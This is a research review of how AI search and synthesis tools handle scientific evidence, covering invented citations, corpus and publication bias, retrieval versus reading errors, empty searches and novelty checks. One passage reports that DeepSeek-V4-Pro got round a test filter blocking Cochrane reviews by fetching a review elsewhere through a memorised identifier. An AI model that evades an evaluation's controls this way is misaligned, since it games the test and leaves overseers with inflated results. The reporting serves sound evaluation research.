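The UK foreign ministry funds a programme that answers officials' questions about development and diplomacy, usually with a review that takes six days of desk research. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026), published by the Governance and Social Development Resource Centre (GSDRC) at the University of Birmingham, describes a test of AI tools in this programme. Ten of the programme's researchers used the tools on 19 of these responses between October 2024 and April 2025. They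 tried a general chatbot, an academic research assistant and a systematic-review tool, none of which the paper names.

The researchers charted each product by how easy it was to use and how much it helped answer the question.

| Rating | Products, of 19 |
|---|---|
| Ideal | 4 |
| Tolerable (useful but hard to use) | 1 |
| Superficial | 11 |
| No use | 3 |

The tools helped most when researchers were first getting to know a topic. They did poorly on complex questions with several parts. Avis and colleagues think this is because officials often ask the programme about new, highly specific or little-researched topics.

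In the pilot, the research assistant also favoured well-cited papers, typically by academics in the Global North. However, Avis and colleagues do not report how many such papers it returned or compare them with what the researchers would have found by hand. If most of the relevant papers came from the Global North, the tool may have reflected the literature accurately.

The ratings also cannot distinguish little-studied topics from complex ones. A question about a fragile state may be hard for an AI tool because few people have studied it, or because it combines economics, politics and security. The researchers' own methods also had a language gap, because one product in the pilot, a regular summary of new research, covered only articles in English.

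### Invented references

More evidence comes from asking models for references without letting them search. These tests show what a model has learned about a literature, but not what a search would find.

In June 2025 Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write six short literature reviews, each with at least 20 references. For each of three disorders, the model wrote a general review and one on digital treatments. The team then searched for every reference in databases and on publishers' websites.

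| Disorder | References | Invented | Real references with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 68 | 4 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

The model was much more reliable on depression, the best-known disorder. Results were mixed when the question was narrower. For binge eating disorder, the share of invented references rose from 17% in the general review to 46% in the review of digital treatments, but for body dysmorphic disorder it fell from 32% to 24%. With only one review of each kind, some of these differences may be due to chance.

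Kim, Kipchumba and Min asked four small or older models for 20 papers, with DOIs, on how people in a given country look for and use information. They did this for ten countries, using five versions of the question, and checked whether each DOI existed in Crossref. About half of the DOIs for the United Kingdom (48%) and South Korea (50%) were not in Crossref, compared with more than 80% for India and Bangladesh. The choice of model made a slightly bigger difference than the country's income level.

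Naser credits this result to a different paper, by Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues (2024). That paper compared the natural sciences with the humanities, using GPT-3.5, and did not compare countries.

A paper whose DOI fails may still be real. In Linardon and colleagues' test, GPT-4o gave the wrong DOI for 38% of the real papers for which it provided one. Journals in poorer countries are also less likely to register DOIs, so a model asked for papers with DOIs may attach a false one to a real Kenyan article. This could exaggerate the difference between countries. On the other hand, a DOI that works may belong to another paper, as did 21 of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to invented references. Kim, Kipchumba and Min included no low-income countries, where the failure rate might be even higher.

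Both tests asked for about 20 references, whether or not the model could correctly cite that many. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) tested four systems, including GPT-4o and the newer ChatGPT 5.1 and Gemini 3, and found more invalid references when the prompt set stricter citation requirements. When the prompt set none, the systems made unsupported claims more often. Davis and Mahmoud conclude that the form of the task matters as well as the difficulty of the topic. Asking for 20 references on a subject with only a dozen papers makes a model more likely to invent some.

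Newer models still invent references when they cannot search, and topics that are hard for one model may be easy for another. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested three models on the intensive care of brain injuries and related conditions. GPT-5.3 invented 27% of its references, Grok-4 50% and DeepSeek-V3 8%. On dangerous pressure in the skull after an injury, 90% of GPT-5.3's references contained some error, compared with none of Grok-4's. This difference suggests that a lack of published research is not the main cause of the errors, because the models should then have struggled with the same topics.

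Search removes much of this problem. Avis and colleagues cite Haman and Školník, who found in 2023 that two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT listed did not exist. Two years later, the pair tested ChatGPT's deep-research tool and found it very effective at identifying real, influential papers. But a search can find those and still miss the obscure papers that matter for a little-studied subject.

### Using findings from one country in another

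When a system finds no local studies, it can say so or answer from studies done elsewhere. Relying on studies from elsewhere is often reasonable, but it assumes that their findings apply locally, and the answer may not mention that assumption.

Suppose a ministry in a poor country asks how much a cash transfer would raise girls' school enrolment. The search finds only trials from rich countries, where enrolment rose by an average of 4 percentage points. The system replies, "Trials show that cash transfers raise girls' enrolment by about 4 points." The sentence is accurate about the trials, but the ministry will read it as a forecast. The full argument is:

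1. In the trials, transfers raised enrolment by 4 points.
2. Everything that affects the size of the effect is the same in the ministry's country as in the trials, or the differences cancel out.
3. Transfers will therefore raise enrolment by about 4 points in the ministry's country.

The system left out the second step. To see how much depends on it, suppose a transfer helps only girls who are out of school because of the cost and have a school within reach, and that 80% of them enrol once their families are paid. The effect is then the share of girls who are out of school because of the cost, times the share of those girls who have a school within reach, times 80%.

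| | Rich-country trials | Poor country, half of these girls near a school | Poor country, a tenth near a school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls out of school because of cost | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of them with a school within reach | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Share of those who enrol once paid | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Rise in enrolment | 4 points | 12 points | 2.4 points |
| Girls paid for each extra girl enrolled | 25 | About 8 | About 42 |

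The rich-country figure is a third of the true figure in one case and well over 50% too high in the other. More trials from rich countries would make the 4-point estimate more precise but wouldn't show which case applies. The ministry could learn more from a household survey of why girls are out of school and how far away the nearest school is, but a search for trials would leave that survey out.

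Finding a few local trials may not solve the problem either. If a system averages 18 trials from rich countries that found an effect of 4 points with two local trials that found 12, it gets 4.8. The local trials are the most relevant evidence, but they count for only a tenth of the average. A careful reviewer would report them separately.

In a 2021 study cited by Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck, Moscona and Sastry argue that much agricultural research serves the priorities of rich countries and is poorly suited to conditions elsewhere. They found that technologies unsuited to local conditions reduce farm productivity more in Africa and Asia than in other regions.

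Language models may make countries look more alike than they are. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* compared models' predictions of life satisfaction with data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models identified the broad factors that correlate with well-being, but they misjudged how much each mattered and understated the differences between countries. Their errors were larger for poorer countries and those with less internet access. The paper attributes this partly to training text that comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places. The study tested predictions of survey answers, so it doesn't show that models make the same mistake when summarizing trials.

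Kim, Kipchumba and Min came closer to measuring the substitution. They counted how many of the real papers that the models named had no visible connection to the country in the prompt. The share varied with the country's income level, but they report only the strength of the association (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1), not its direction. A better test would be to ask a search-based system about countries with and without local trials and record how often its answers state where the evidence comes from.

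Some findings do apply widely. A vaccine may protect people in much the same way in two countries even if their schools and incomes differ, although the local strain of the disease could still matter. For many questions about poor countries, studies from elsewhere are also the best evidence available, and refusing to use them would leave the ministry with none. The system could add one sentence naming the countries where the trials took place and the conditions that would have to match for the findings to apply.

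### Advantages of small and regional literatures

A small literature can be easier to cover. If only 12 trials exist and the search finds them all, an assistant that reads 20 papers can use every one, so a ranking rule that favours famous papers excludes none of them. A large literature can also give false confidence. In Sun and Guo's test, answers changed from right to wrong more often on well-studied topics.

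AI tools may also cover regional research better than the databases many human reviewers use. A tool that searches all of OpenAlex has access to 2.7 times as many articles from African journals as someone searching Scopus, although many of the records for those articles are of poor quality, which reduces the advantage.

Language may also become less of a barrier. Human reviewers often leave out studies in other languages because translation is slow and expensive, although in medicine this has rarely changed their conclusions. A language model can translate a Portuguese trial in seconds and write a second search query in Portuguese. More of the literature may also be published in English. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) cites a study reporting that AI-assisted writing is growing fastest among non-English-speaking and less established scientists.

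A system that can read other languages may still rely on English sources. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) examined the sources that chatbots cited when answering questions about regional news. Most of the regions were not English-speaking, yet English Wikipedia was the most cited source, and nine of the ten most cited sources were mainly in English. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, however, often cited local sites for Hindi and Russian news. News sites are easier to find than journal articles, so the result may not apply to scientific searches. A provider could test its own system by running each query in both English and the local language, then counting the relevant studies that only the local-language search found.

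## Telling missed evidence from misread evidence

Suppose an AI system reports that cash transfers don't raise girls' school attendance, but a careful review says they do. The corpus may have lacked the trials that found a benefit, the search may have missed them, or the model may have left them out. Or the model may have used all the right trials but misunderstood them. The answer can look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, a library login won't help a model that misreads the trials it already has.

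Researchers separate missed evidence from misread evidence by removing one source of error at a time. If a model has all the right studies and still reaches the wrong conclusion, a better search would not have helped.

### Giving a model the right studies

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a test built from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each of its 284 questions asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The model is given the studies that the reviewers used, so it doesn't have to search for them. It picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

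The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions (95% confidence interval 56% to 68%), and GPT-4.1 agreed on 60.4%. There were 53 questions that every model got wrong.

One of those 53 was whether methylphenidate, a stimulant, reduces fatigue. DeepSeek V3 answered that it does, because in the one study it was given, fatigue scores fell significantly among patients who took the drug but not among those who took a placebo. That pattern does not show that the two groups differed, and the reviewers had found no difference between them.

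The models were worst at recognising uncertainty. They seldom chose "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference", which is a much stronger claim. One question compared daily COVID-19 tests with ten days of isolation for people exposed at school. In the only study, the ratio of infection rates was 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.22. Daily testing might therefore have cut infections by a quarter or raised them by a fifth. Many test results for staff were also missing, and the reviewers called the effect uncertain. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", and no other model got it right.

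Polzak and colleagues conclude that models accept weak studies too readily. As evidence, they report that DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every source, read alone, supported the Cochrane reviewers' answer, and 41% when none did. This comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 itself judged what each source supported. When a question has only one source, judging that source is nearly the same task as answering the question. A better comparison uses the reviewers' ratings of how certain the evidence is. The models matched the reviewers' conclusions more often when the evidence was more certain.

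Prompting the models to grade each study's design before answering did not solve the problem. The five weakest models improved, but several of the strongest got worse. DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

The team also gave the models abstracts alone, which tests whether full text changes a conclusion. The best models usually did better with full text, which raised DeepSeek R1's accuracy by 4.8%. Many of the weakest models did better with abstracts, probably because they handle long documents badly. Only 114 of the 329 articles were available in full, so the test may understate the benefit for strong models.

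MedEvidence includes only reviews with 12 or fewer references, all with abstracts in PubMed, and excludes questions when the supplied texts lack the necessary numbers. It therefore doesn't test models on the large, scattered literatures where reading is probably hardest.

The models also date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) used a different set of questions drawn from systematic reviews. In that study, GPT-5 beat the much smaller GPT-4o-mini by only 2% to 6% on each task, and both were weak at judging the quality of evidence.

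### Searching a complete corpus

The opposite approach is to let the system search, but only in a corpus known to contain everything it needs. If a study is missing from the answer, the system must have either failed to find it or left it out when writing.

In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) built a test from 63 papers on machine learning and language technology. Chaganti turned each paper's title and abstract into a research question and treated the papers it cited, 17.7 on average, as the correct sources. The corpus of 1,062 documents contains all 63 papers and everything they cite. Qwen3-4B, a small model running on a laptop, searched the corpus and wrote a report with citations.

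The share of correct sources that the report cites is the product of two other shares:

citation recall = share of correct sources retrieved × share of those that the model cites

The reports cited about 40% of the correct sources. The search had retrieved fewer than half of them, and the model cited most of those. Chaganti concludes that better retrieval is the main way to improve coverage.

However, better retrieval would help less than the formula suggests. When the search supplied fewer than half of the correct sources, the model cited over 80% of those it received. When Chaganti skipped the search and gave the model all the correct sources, it cited only about 60% of them. Because the share cited depends on the share retrieved, doubling the share retrieved does not double the recall.

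Chaganti also checked whether the cited sources supported the claims attached to them. Whether they did depended mainly on how much of each source the model saw. When the model saw 400 characters of each source, an automatic checker found support for 45% of cited claims in the reports based on searches and 37% in those based on the correct sources. When the model saw 1,500 characters, both figures were 58%. Seeing more of each source made the citations more accurate but did not increase the share of correct sources cited.

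This test uses one team's reference list as the set of correct sources, but researchers cite papers for many reasons besides evidence. A report could omit a third of such a list and still answer the question well. The model is also far smaller than those used in commercial research tools.

### Following each article through the system

*MetaSyn* tests larger models and shows the stage at which a study is lost. It contains 422 meta-analyses from *Nature* Portfolio journals and a shared corpus of 140,585 PubMed records. Every record has an identifier, so the team could check whether each study included by the human reviewers was retrieved, and whether the final report then listed it as included.

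The table shows results for the 86 meta-analyses reserved for testing. In the single-call system, GPT-5.4 read 200 titles and abstracts at once and wrote a report. GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent, ran several searches with the same model.

| System and search results | Reviewers' studies retrieved | Reviewers' studies listed in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, ordinary search | 91.7% | 48.4% |
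| Single call, reviewers' studies ranked first | 100% | 48.6% |
| Single call, reviewers' studies only | 100% | 48.0% |
| GPT-Researcher, ordinary search | 72.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT-Researcher, reviewers' studies ranked first | 93.6% | 48.8% |

For the single-call system, perfect retrieval made almost no difference. When GPT-5.4 received only studies that belonged in the review, it listed fewer than half of them, and eight of the 86 reports listed none. When the right studies came first in the search results, simply keeping the first 12 results would have recovered 74.4% of them, more than the system did. GPT-Researcher gained much more from a better search, because its ordinary search had missed more.

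The test of the Spanish plume literature supported the same conclusion, since Codex left out five of the 18 substantial articles even when it had every PDF.

The losses depend partly on how a system selects studies. MetaSyn's own system, which screens candidates in batches before writing, retrieved 79.3% of the reviewers' studies but accepted only about half of those. It gave the model at most 500 characters of each abstract during screening, which may have cut off relevant details. Elicit's abstract screening, by contrast, kept 96.9% of relevant papers in the test by Tang and colleagues.

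Screening can also look accurate even when it loses most of the evidence. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports that AI screening lost between 26% and 82% of the relevant studies in each of five reviews. In the worst case, 91% of the decisions were still correct, because most candidates were irrelevant and the model rejected them. Two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus, were not clearly more accurate than older ones.

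A study missing from a report's list may still have influenced its conclusion, since GPT-5.4 had read the abstract. MetaSyn therefore also labelled each conclusion as positive, negative or mixed and compared it with the reviewers' label. Across 12 combinations of model and search, the labels matched in 51% to 62% of cases. Combinations that listed a larger share of the studies did not consistently match more often. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, a better search raised the share of studies listed from 45.4% to 51.2%, while the share of matching conclusions fell from 59.3% to 51.2%. That fall is only seven of 86 cases and could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that finding more studies improved the conclusions.

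### How much a better search improves the text

Samuel, Martin and colleagues, in *Beyond Relevance*, measured the connection between search and writing on other kinds of material. They divided the information a good answer needs into separate facts, then counted how many the search results contained and how many the final text reported with a suitable citation. They combined 15 search setups with several report-writing systems.

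On a test using news articles, a system that searched only once included more of the needed facts in its reports when its search results were better. With a basic keyword search, the top 20 results contained 55% of the needed facts and the reports contained 45%. With one of the best setups, the results contained 85% and the reports 61%, so the reports gained about half as much as the search results. Across all 15 setups, coverage in the reports had a correlation of 0.81 with a measure of search coverage that discounts repeated facts.

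The correlation was only 0.29 for a system that searched repeatedly, looking for gaps after each round. Its reports contained 49.0% of the facts both with the basic keyword search and with a setup whose top results contained 84% of them. Repeated searching can make up for a weak search engine, but this system also didn't benefit from a better one.

These results may not carry over to scientific papers. A news report needs each fact only once, so a second article on the same event adds little. A second trial with the same result, however, is new evidence on a scientific question.

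### Conclusions that grow in the writing

A model can find and select the right study and still report more than the study showed. Suppose a trial's abstract says that cash transfers raised attendance among 400 girls in one district. A summary that says "cash transfers raise girls' attendance" leaves out the sample size and the setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

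- described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective";
- put a result in the present tense;
- recommended an action.

Among 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many percentage points higher the share with a generalised conclusion was among the summaries than among the original texts, under three prompts.

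| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The paper's headline range of 26% to 73% comes from the first three models. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2 70B, also fell within that range on these abstracts, at 30 to 36 points. For the versions of Claude, the difference was between −1 and 20 points. Asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse for the first three but reduced it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

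People also generalise when they summarise research, but these models did so more. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of medical articles by several of the models with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

The definition is broad enough that changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" counts as a generalisation, although many readers would see little difference. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, and some probably were. The models also date from March 2025 or earlier.

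This kind of error can also hide a gap in the corpus, as when a system uses only Mexican and Brazilian trials to draw a conclusion about cash transfers in general.

### Slanted and false sources

A model might correct for bias in the papers it searches by detecting conflicts between them and what it learned in training. Two experiments provide evidence on whether models do this.

Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) collected 1,117 articles on COVID-19 for *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*. Some promoted treatments that health agencies had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and others reflected mainstream medicine. The team sorted the texts into six groups by which words tended to appear together in them, then asked four models questions with and without passages from each group.

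The answers usually became more similar to the texts when the models were given the passages. For texts that promoted hydroxychloroquine and similar drugs, average similarity in meaning rose from 0.80 to 0.87, where 1 is the maximum. It rose more, from 0.73 to 0.83, for texts about the pandemic's effects on mental health. An answer based on any passage will tend to resemble it, and the team did not count wrong answers, so the rise does not show that the models adopted false beliefs about treatments.

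The paper also gives an example in which Gemini 2.0 Flash first rejected hydroxychloroquine and then recommended it. The model had no retrieved passages, but the second prompt described a point of view and instructed the model to answer in line with it. The example shows that a model can follow a slanted instruction, which is a different problem from a slanted corpus.

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of the corpus. It asked models to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses under several conditions. In one, the model had no sources. In another, it searched 25,000 abstracts, of which 2,250 were the right ones. In a third, it received all the right abstracts, and in the last, it received those abstracts with their factual claims reversed. Three AI judges scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one.

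| Model | No sources | Ordinary search | All the right abstracts | Reversed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 2.90 | 3.17 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 2.70 | 2.94 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.77 | 2.31 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.27 | 2.63 | 2.72 | 1.03 |

The two strongest models did as well with an ordinary search as they did when given exactly the right abstracts. Both also scored fairly well with no sources, so they may have known many of the conclusions from training. In a test like this, a model's prior knowledge can hide the effect of missing studies.

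That knowledge did not protect against the reversed abstracts. Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 2.90 with nothing to read and 1.01 after reading them. Ha and colleagues call this a failure to reject wrong information. In other circumstances, though, a user might want the system to defer to its sources, because a system that rejects them whenever they contradict its training would ignore new discoveries. A human reviewer who received only reversed abstracts might have been misled too.

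Usually, each paper in a real corpus is roughly accurate but too few of the failures are included, so no single abstract looks suspicious. MedMeta shows that models follow an entirely false corpus, but not how far a one-sided selection of true studies would shift their conclusions.

### Published reviews as a yardstick

Most of these experiments count an answer as right if it agrees with a published review. Reviews are the best standard available for most questions, but they can miss evidence too. When Lau and Golder tested Elicit, it found 11 eligible publications that the human reviewers had not.

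Test designers often further narrow the set of studies a search is scored against by keeping only those that are easy to trace. On average, MetaSyn's team could match 67.7% of the studies listed in a review to PubMed records for its 86 test reviews, and 51.6% for the full set of 422. The search that found 91.7% of the reviewers' studies was therefore scored only on the matched ones. If it could not find any of the unmatched studies, it found only about 62% of all the studies the reviewers used.

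A gap that the review and the AI system share is harder to detect. In the earlier example, ten of the 20 cash-transfer trials had an effect of 0.40 and ten had none, so the true average was 0.20. If journals had published only ten of the trials, nine successes and one failure, a review that found all ten would report an average of 0.36. An AI system that found nine of those ten would have a recall of 90% against the review, but it would have found only 45% of all the trials. Its average would be close to the review's, so a test against the review would also mark its conclusion as correct.

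Now suppose a better system finds the ten published trials and six of the unpublished failures. Its average is about 0.23, much closer to the truth. But scoring the system against the review penalises it for finding evidence that the reviewers missed. Its precision is only 10/16, or 63%, and its estimate looks too low.

An AI system may also find the review itself and copy the answer. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tried to prevent this in a test based on about 9,100 Cochrane reviews. Their software removed Cochrane pages from the search results, along with anything published after the review in question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro at first got around this filter by using a review's identifier, which it had memorised, to request the article from another database. The team then blocked that route.

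Jung and colleagues split each conclusion into single facts and scored how well the system's facts matched the reviewers'. The best of eight systems scored 0.337 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were 0.020 to 0.172 higher when the systems could access the reviews. Leaving the reviews in the corpus can therefore make a system look better at weighing evidence than it is.

A true statement counts against a system if the review does not support it, so the low scores do not mean that two-thirds of the statements were false. The scoring also depends on judgement. When two doctors checked whether a review supported or contradicted individual facts, they agreed on 69% of them.

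Many tests use AI models as judges because expert time is expensive. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested these judges by planting a single fault in an agent's work or its final report and asking them to score the versions with and without the fault. The best judges gave the faulty version a lower score in fewer than 55% of cases. Many planted faults were small, and a tie counted as a failure, so judges may do better with large errors. In MedMeta, the AI judges' scores correlated well with those of people with medical training (0.81). MedEvidence doesn't need AI judges because its questions are multiple choice.

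### A direct test of corpus bias

To measure how corpus bias affects conclusions, researchers would need a question for which they know all the studies, including the unpublished ones. They could then give the same AI system three versions of the corpus:

1. all the studies;
2. only the published studies;
3. a random selection, with as many studies as the second version.

The random selection is needed because the published corpus differs from the full one in two ways: it is smaller and it is biased. Let A be the system's average answer over many runs, with many different random selections for the third version. The error from the published corpus then has three parts:

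A(published) − truth = [A(published) − A(random)] + [A(random) − A(full)] + [A(full) − truth]

The first part is the effect of biased selection, the second is the effect of having fewer studies, and the third is the error that remains when the evidence is complete. Running each version twice, once with the system searching for documents and once with every document supplied, would separate search errors from reading errors.

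The antidepressant trials could serve as a first case. By the FDA's figures, the average effect was 0.31 in all 74 trials and 0.37 in the 51 published ones, so selection alone would put a perfect reader of the published trials off by 0.06. Suppose an AI system answered 0.33 from the full set, 0.34 from random sets of 51 and 0.43 from the published set. Its total error on the published set would be 0.12, with 0.02 from reading, 0.01 from having fewer studies and 0.09 from the selection. The error from selection would be larger than the perfect reader's 0.06, perhaps because the system gave extra weight to positive trials.

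The researchers would also have to stop the model from answering from memory, since antidepressants are a famous case. They could replace the drugs' names with invented ones and check that the model does poorly without sources. To measure the effect of selective reporting separately, they could also run a version that gives the model the FDA's accounts of the trials instead of the journals'.

Nobody appears to have run this test in full, although several experiments cover parts of it. Marshall and colleagues removed studies from thousands of meta-analyses, but they recalculated the results statistically, without an AI system. Sun and Guo varied how far a system searched but not the contents of its corpus. MedMeta changed the content of the studies but not which ones were present. An experiment that removes all the source papers tests what a system does without evidence, not how it handles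 a biased selection.

Most of the materials already exist. The four meta-analyses that Konno and colleagues compared would allow a similar test of language. In one of them, on abandoned rice fields, adding the Japanese studies reversed the average effect. Cochrane's data could supply many more questions, but only with the studies that its reviewers found.

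## What an empty search shows

Suppose a ministry asks whether cash transfers keep girls in school when the money goes to their grandmothers. An AI system searches, finds no trial of such payments, and reports that there is "no evidence" of a benefit. A reader could take that phrase to mean any of four things.

| Statement | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| The effect was tested and is absent | Trials large enough to rule out a benefit worth having |
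| Nobody has tested the effect | A complete record of research, published and unpublished |
| The corpus holds no test of it | A check of every document in the corpus |
| This search found no test | The search results alone |

An empty search doesn't prove that nobody has tested the payments. A search will find no trial if none has been run, but it may also miss a trial that is in the corpus, or the corpus may lack a trial that exists.

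If the system finds no trials, it has no basis for claiming that the effect is absent. If the ministry drops its plan because of the empty search, it is treating a lack of information as evidence against the plan.

Publication bias complicates this a little. If someone tested payments to grandmothers but never published the result, that result was probably disappointing, as with the unpublished antidepressant trials. But the empty search doesn't show that anyone ran such a trial.

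### How much an empty search proves

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a relevant study exists, and let r be the probability that the search would find it. The search can come back empty in two ways. Either the study exists and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − r), or there is no study, which has probability 1 − p. The two add up to 1 − pr, so:

probability that a study exists after an empty search = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

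The table uses the World Bank's recall figures for ImpactAI (45% and 88%) and two that *MetaSyn* reports for the top 100 results (about 65% and 84%).

| Chance of a study before the search | After, if r = 45% | After, if r = 65% | After, if r = 84% | After, if r = 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 35% | 26% | 14% | 11% |
| 90% | 83% | 76% | 59% | 52% |

On a popular subject, where a study seemed almost certain to exist before the search, one is still slightly more likely than not to exist after even the best of these searches finds nothing. On an obscure subject, the searcher ends up nearly sure that there is no study, but was already 90% sure before searching. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on p, a judgement about how likely researchers were to have asked the question.

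The value of r should cover every step from publication to answer. If the corpus holds 60% of published studies and the search finds 88% of those, r is about 53%, and an empty search only lowers the chance that the study exists from 50% to 32%. If nobody published the study, r is close to zero, and an empty search provides almost no information about whether it exists.

An empty search is better evidence that there isn't a large literature than that there isn't a single study. If five trials exist and the search has an independent 45% chance of finding each one, it will miss all five 5% of the time. But the misses may not be independent. If all five papers say "stipends" and the search doesn't connect that word with cash transfers, it may miss all of them.

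An embedding search always returns something, so it counts as empty only when a person or a model decides that none of the results are relevant. Users can also misread the result counts. Tay (2026), in *The Return of the Hit Count in academic AI search?*, describes a search on the digital library JSTOR that displayed 52 results chosen from 10,526. Tay thinks the larger number is most likely the size of the candidate pool that the system gathered before ranking, not a count of matching papers. A user who finds nothing useful among the 52 shouldn't conclude that 10,526 relevant papers lack the answer.

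### Removing the paper that holds the answer

Ideally, a system would abstain, or refuse to answer, when its corpus lacks the evidence. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, tested this with an assistant that a research group can run on its own computers to search its own papers. The assistant answered 50 multiple-choice biology questions, each of which depended on one paper, once with the full corpus and once with the source papers removed. The team also cut off internet access so that the assistant couldn't find the papers online.

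| | Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.8 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, paper present | 64% | 54% | 40% |
| Correct, paper removed | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Refused, paper present | 30% | 42% | 34% |
| Refused, paper removed | 86% | 92% | 80% |

The most useful comparison covers the questions that each of the three models had answered correctly with the paper present (32, 27 and 20). Once the paper was removed, the models refused to answer 88%, 89% and 80% of these questions, and gave wrong answers to only three, one and none.

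The same assistant also did well when asked about papers that don't exist. Of 100 invented references, the two Qwen models refused 98 and 100. The third model refused at least 72, and most of its other responses were blank. None of the three falsely cited a paper in the corpus.

A refusal is still a weak sign that the paper is missing, because the models also refused 30% to 42% of the questions when they had the paper. If the paper is as likely to be in the corpus as not, the chance that it is there after a refusal is 26% to 31%, depending on the model.

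Refusals also depend on the search method. In a larger test, Fischer and colleagues asked 199 questions whose source papers were all in the corpus. When the models received only the five documents closest to the question, Qwen3.6 refused 75% of the questions and Qwen3.8 refused 50%. When they could search repeatedly and read whole papers from the same corpus, those rates fell to 25% and 28%. Many of the simpler system's refusals therefore came from poor search, though a user might have concluded that the corpus lacked the relevant papers.

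The removal test covers an unusually simple kind of gap. Each question needed one fact from one paper, so removing the paper left the model with little evidence. Being good at abstaining protects a system much better against an empty corpus than against a biased one. If a corpus has 14 trials in which cash transfers worked but lacks six in which they failed, the search returns plenty of evidence and the system has no obvious reason to refuse.

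### Saying why the system found nothing

When MuninAI looks up a particular paper and fails to get an answer, it records the reason:

- **Not found:** it read the paper, and the answer isn't there.
- **Extraction failed:** it has the paper but can't read it, for example because the pages are scanned images.
- **Out of scope:** the paper is in the corpus but outside the part that the user chose to search.
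- **Resolution miss:** the paper isn't in the corpus, and the assistant can't download it.
- **Ambiguous:** the reference fits several papers.

Only "not found" gives information about what the paper contains. The other labels indicate different fixes, such as converting the scan to text or widening the search.

The assistant also shows how many results a search found in the user's chosen part of the corpus and how many it would have found in the whole corpus. A user who limited a search to African trials, for example, can then see that the filter removed the results. For longer reports, the system logs every paper it discards after reading the abstract and gives a reason, because users otherwise can't tell a wrongly discarded paper from a missing one.

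These records help only with papers the system knows about, such as a trial it found cited in another article but couldn't obtain. They can't include a trial that no document in its corpus mentions.

### Ideas that AI systems call new

AI systems that propose their own research need to check whether an idea is new, and many treat an empty search as proof that it is. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. To check an idea, it sends up to ten queries to Semantic Scholar and reviews up to ten results from each. If it finds no clear match, it labels the idea novel.

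In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave the AI Scientist two ideas about reducing the energy that recommendation software uses, and it generated ten more. It labelled all 12 novel. Several were well known, including micro-batching, a standard way of training a model on small groups of examples. Another idea was "e-fold cross-validation", a recent method for testing models. Semantic Scholar had papers using that exact name, but the AI Scientist's manuscript on the method cited none of them.

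The corpus therefore didn't cause the error in that case. Beel and colleagues suspect that the system matched keywords without understanding the research. Their test covered one topic, and the system ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Its results also varied, since it had sometimes labelled ideas as not novel in earlier trials.

A later audit, *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found that many novelty checks now make the opposite mistake. The team disguised 95 published papers as 380 new proposals. They gave each check a proposal and a pool of about 20 papers, first with the original paper included and then without it. They also tested the checks on 400 AI-generated ideas that matched work researchers later published. The table shows results for four of the seven existing checks and for ClaimNov, a check the team built.

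| Check | Disguises rejected, original present | Disguises rejected, original removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | 380 of 380 | 91 of 380 | 52% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 of 380 | 260 of 380 | 98.5% |
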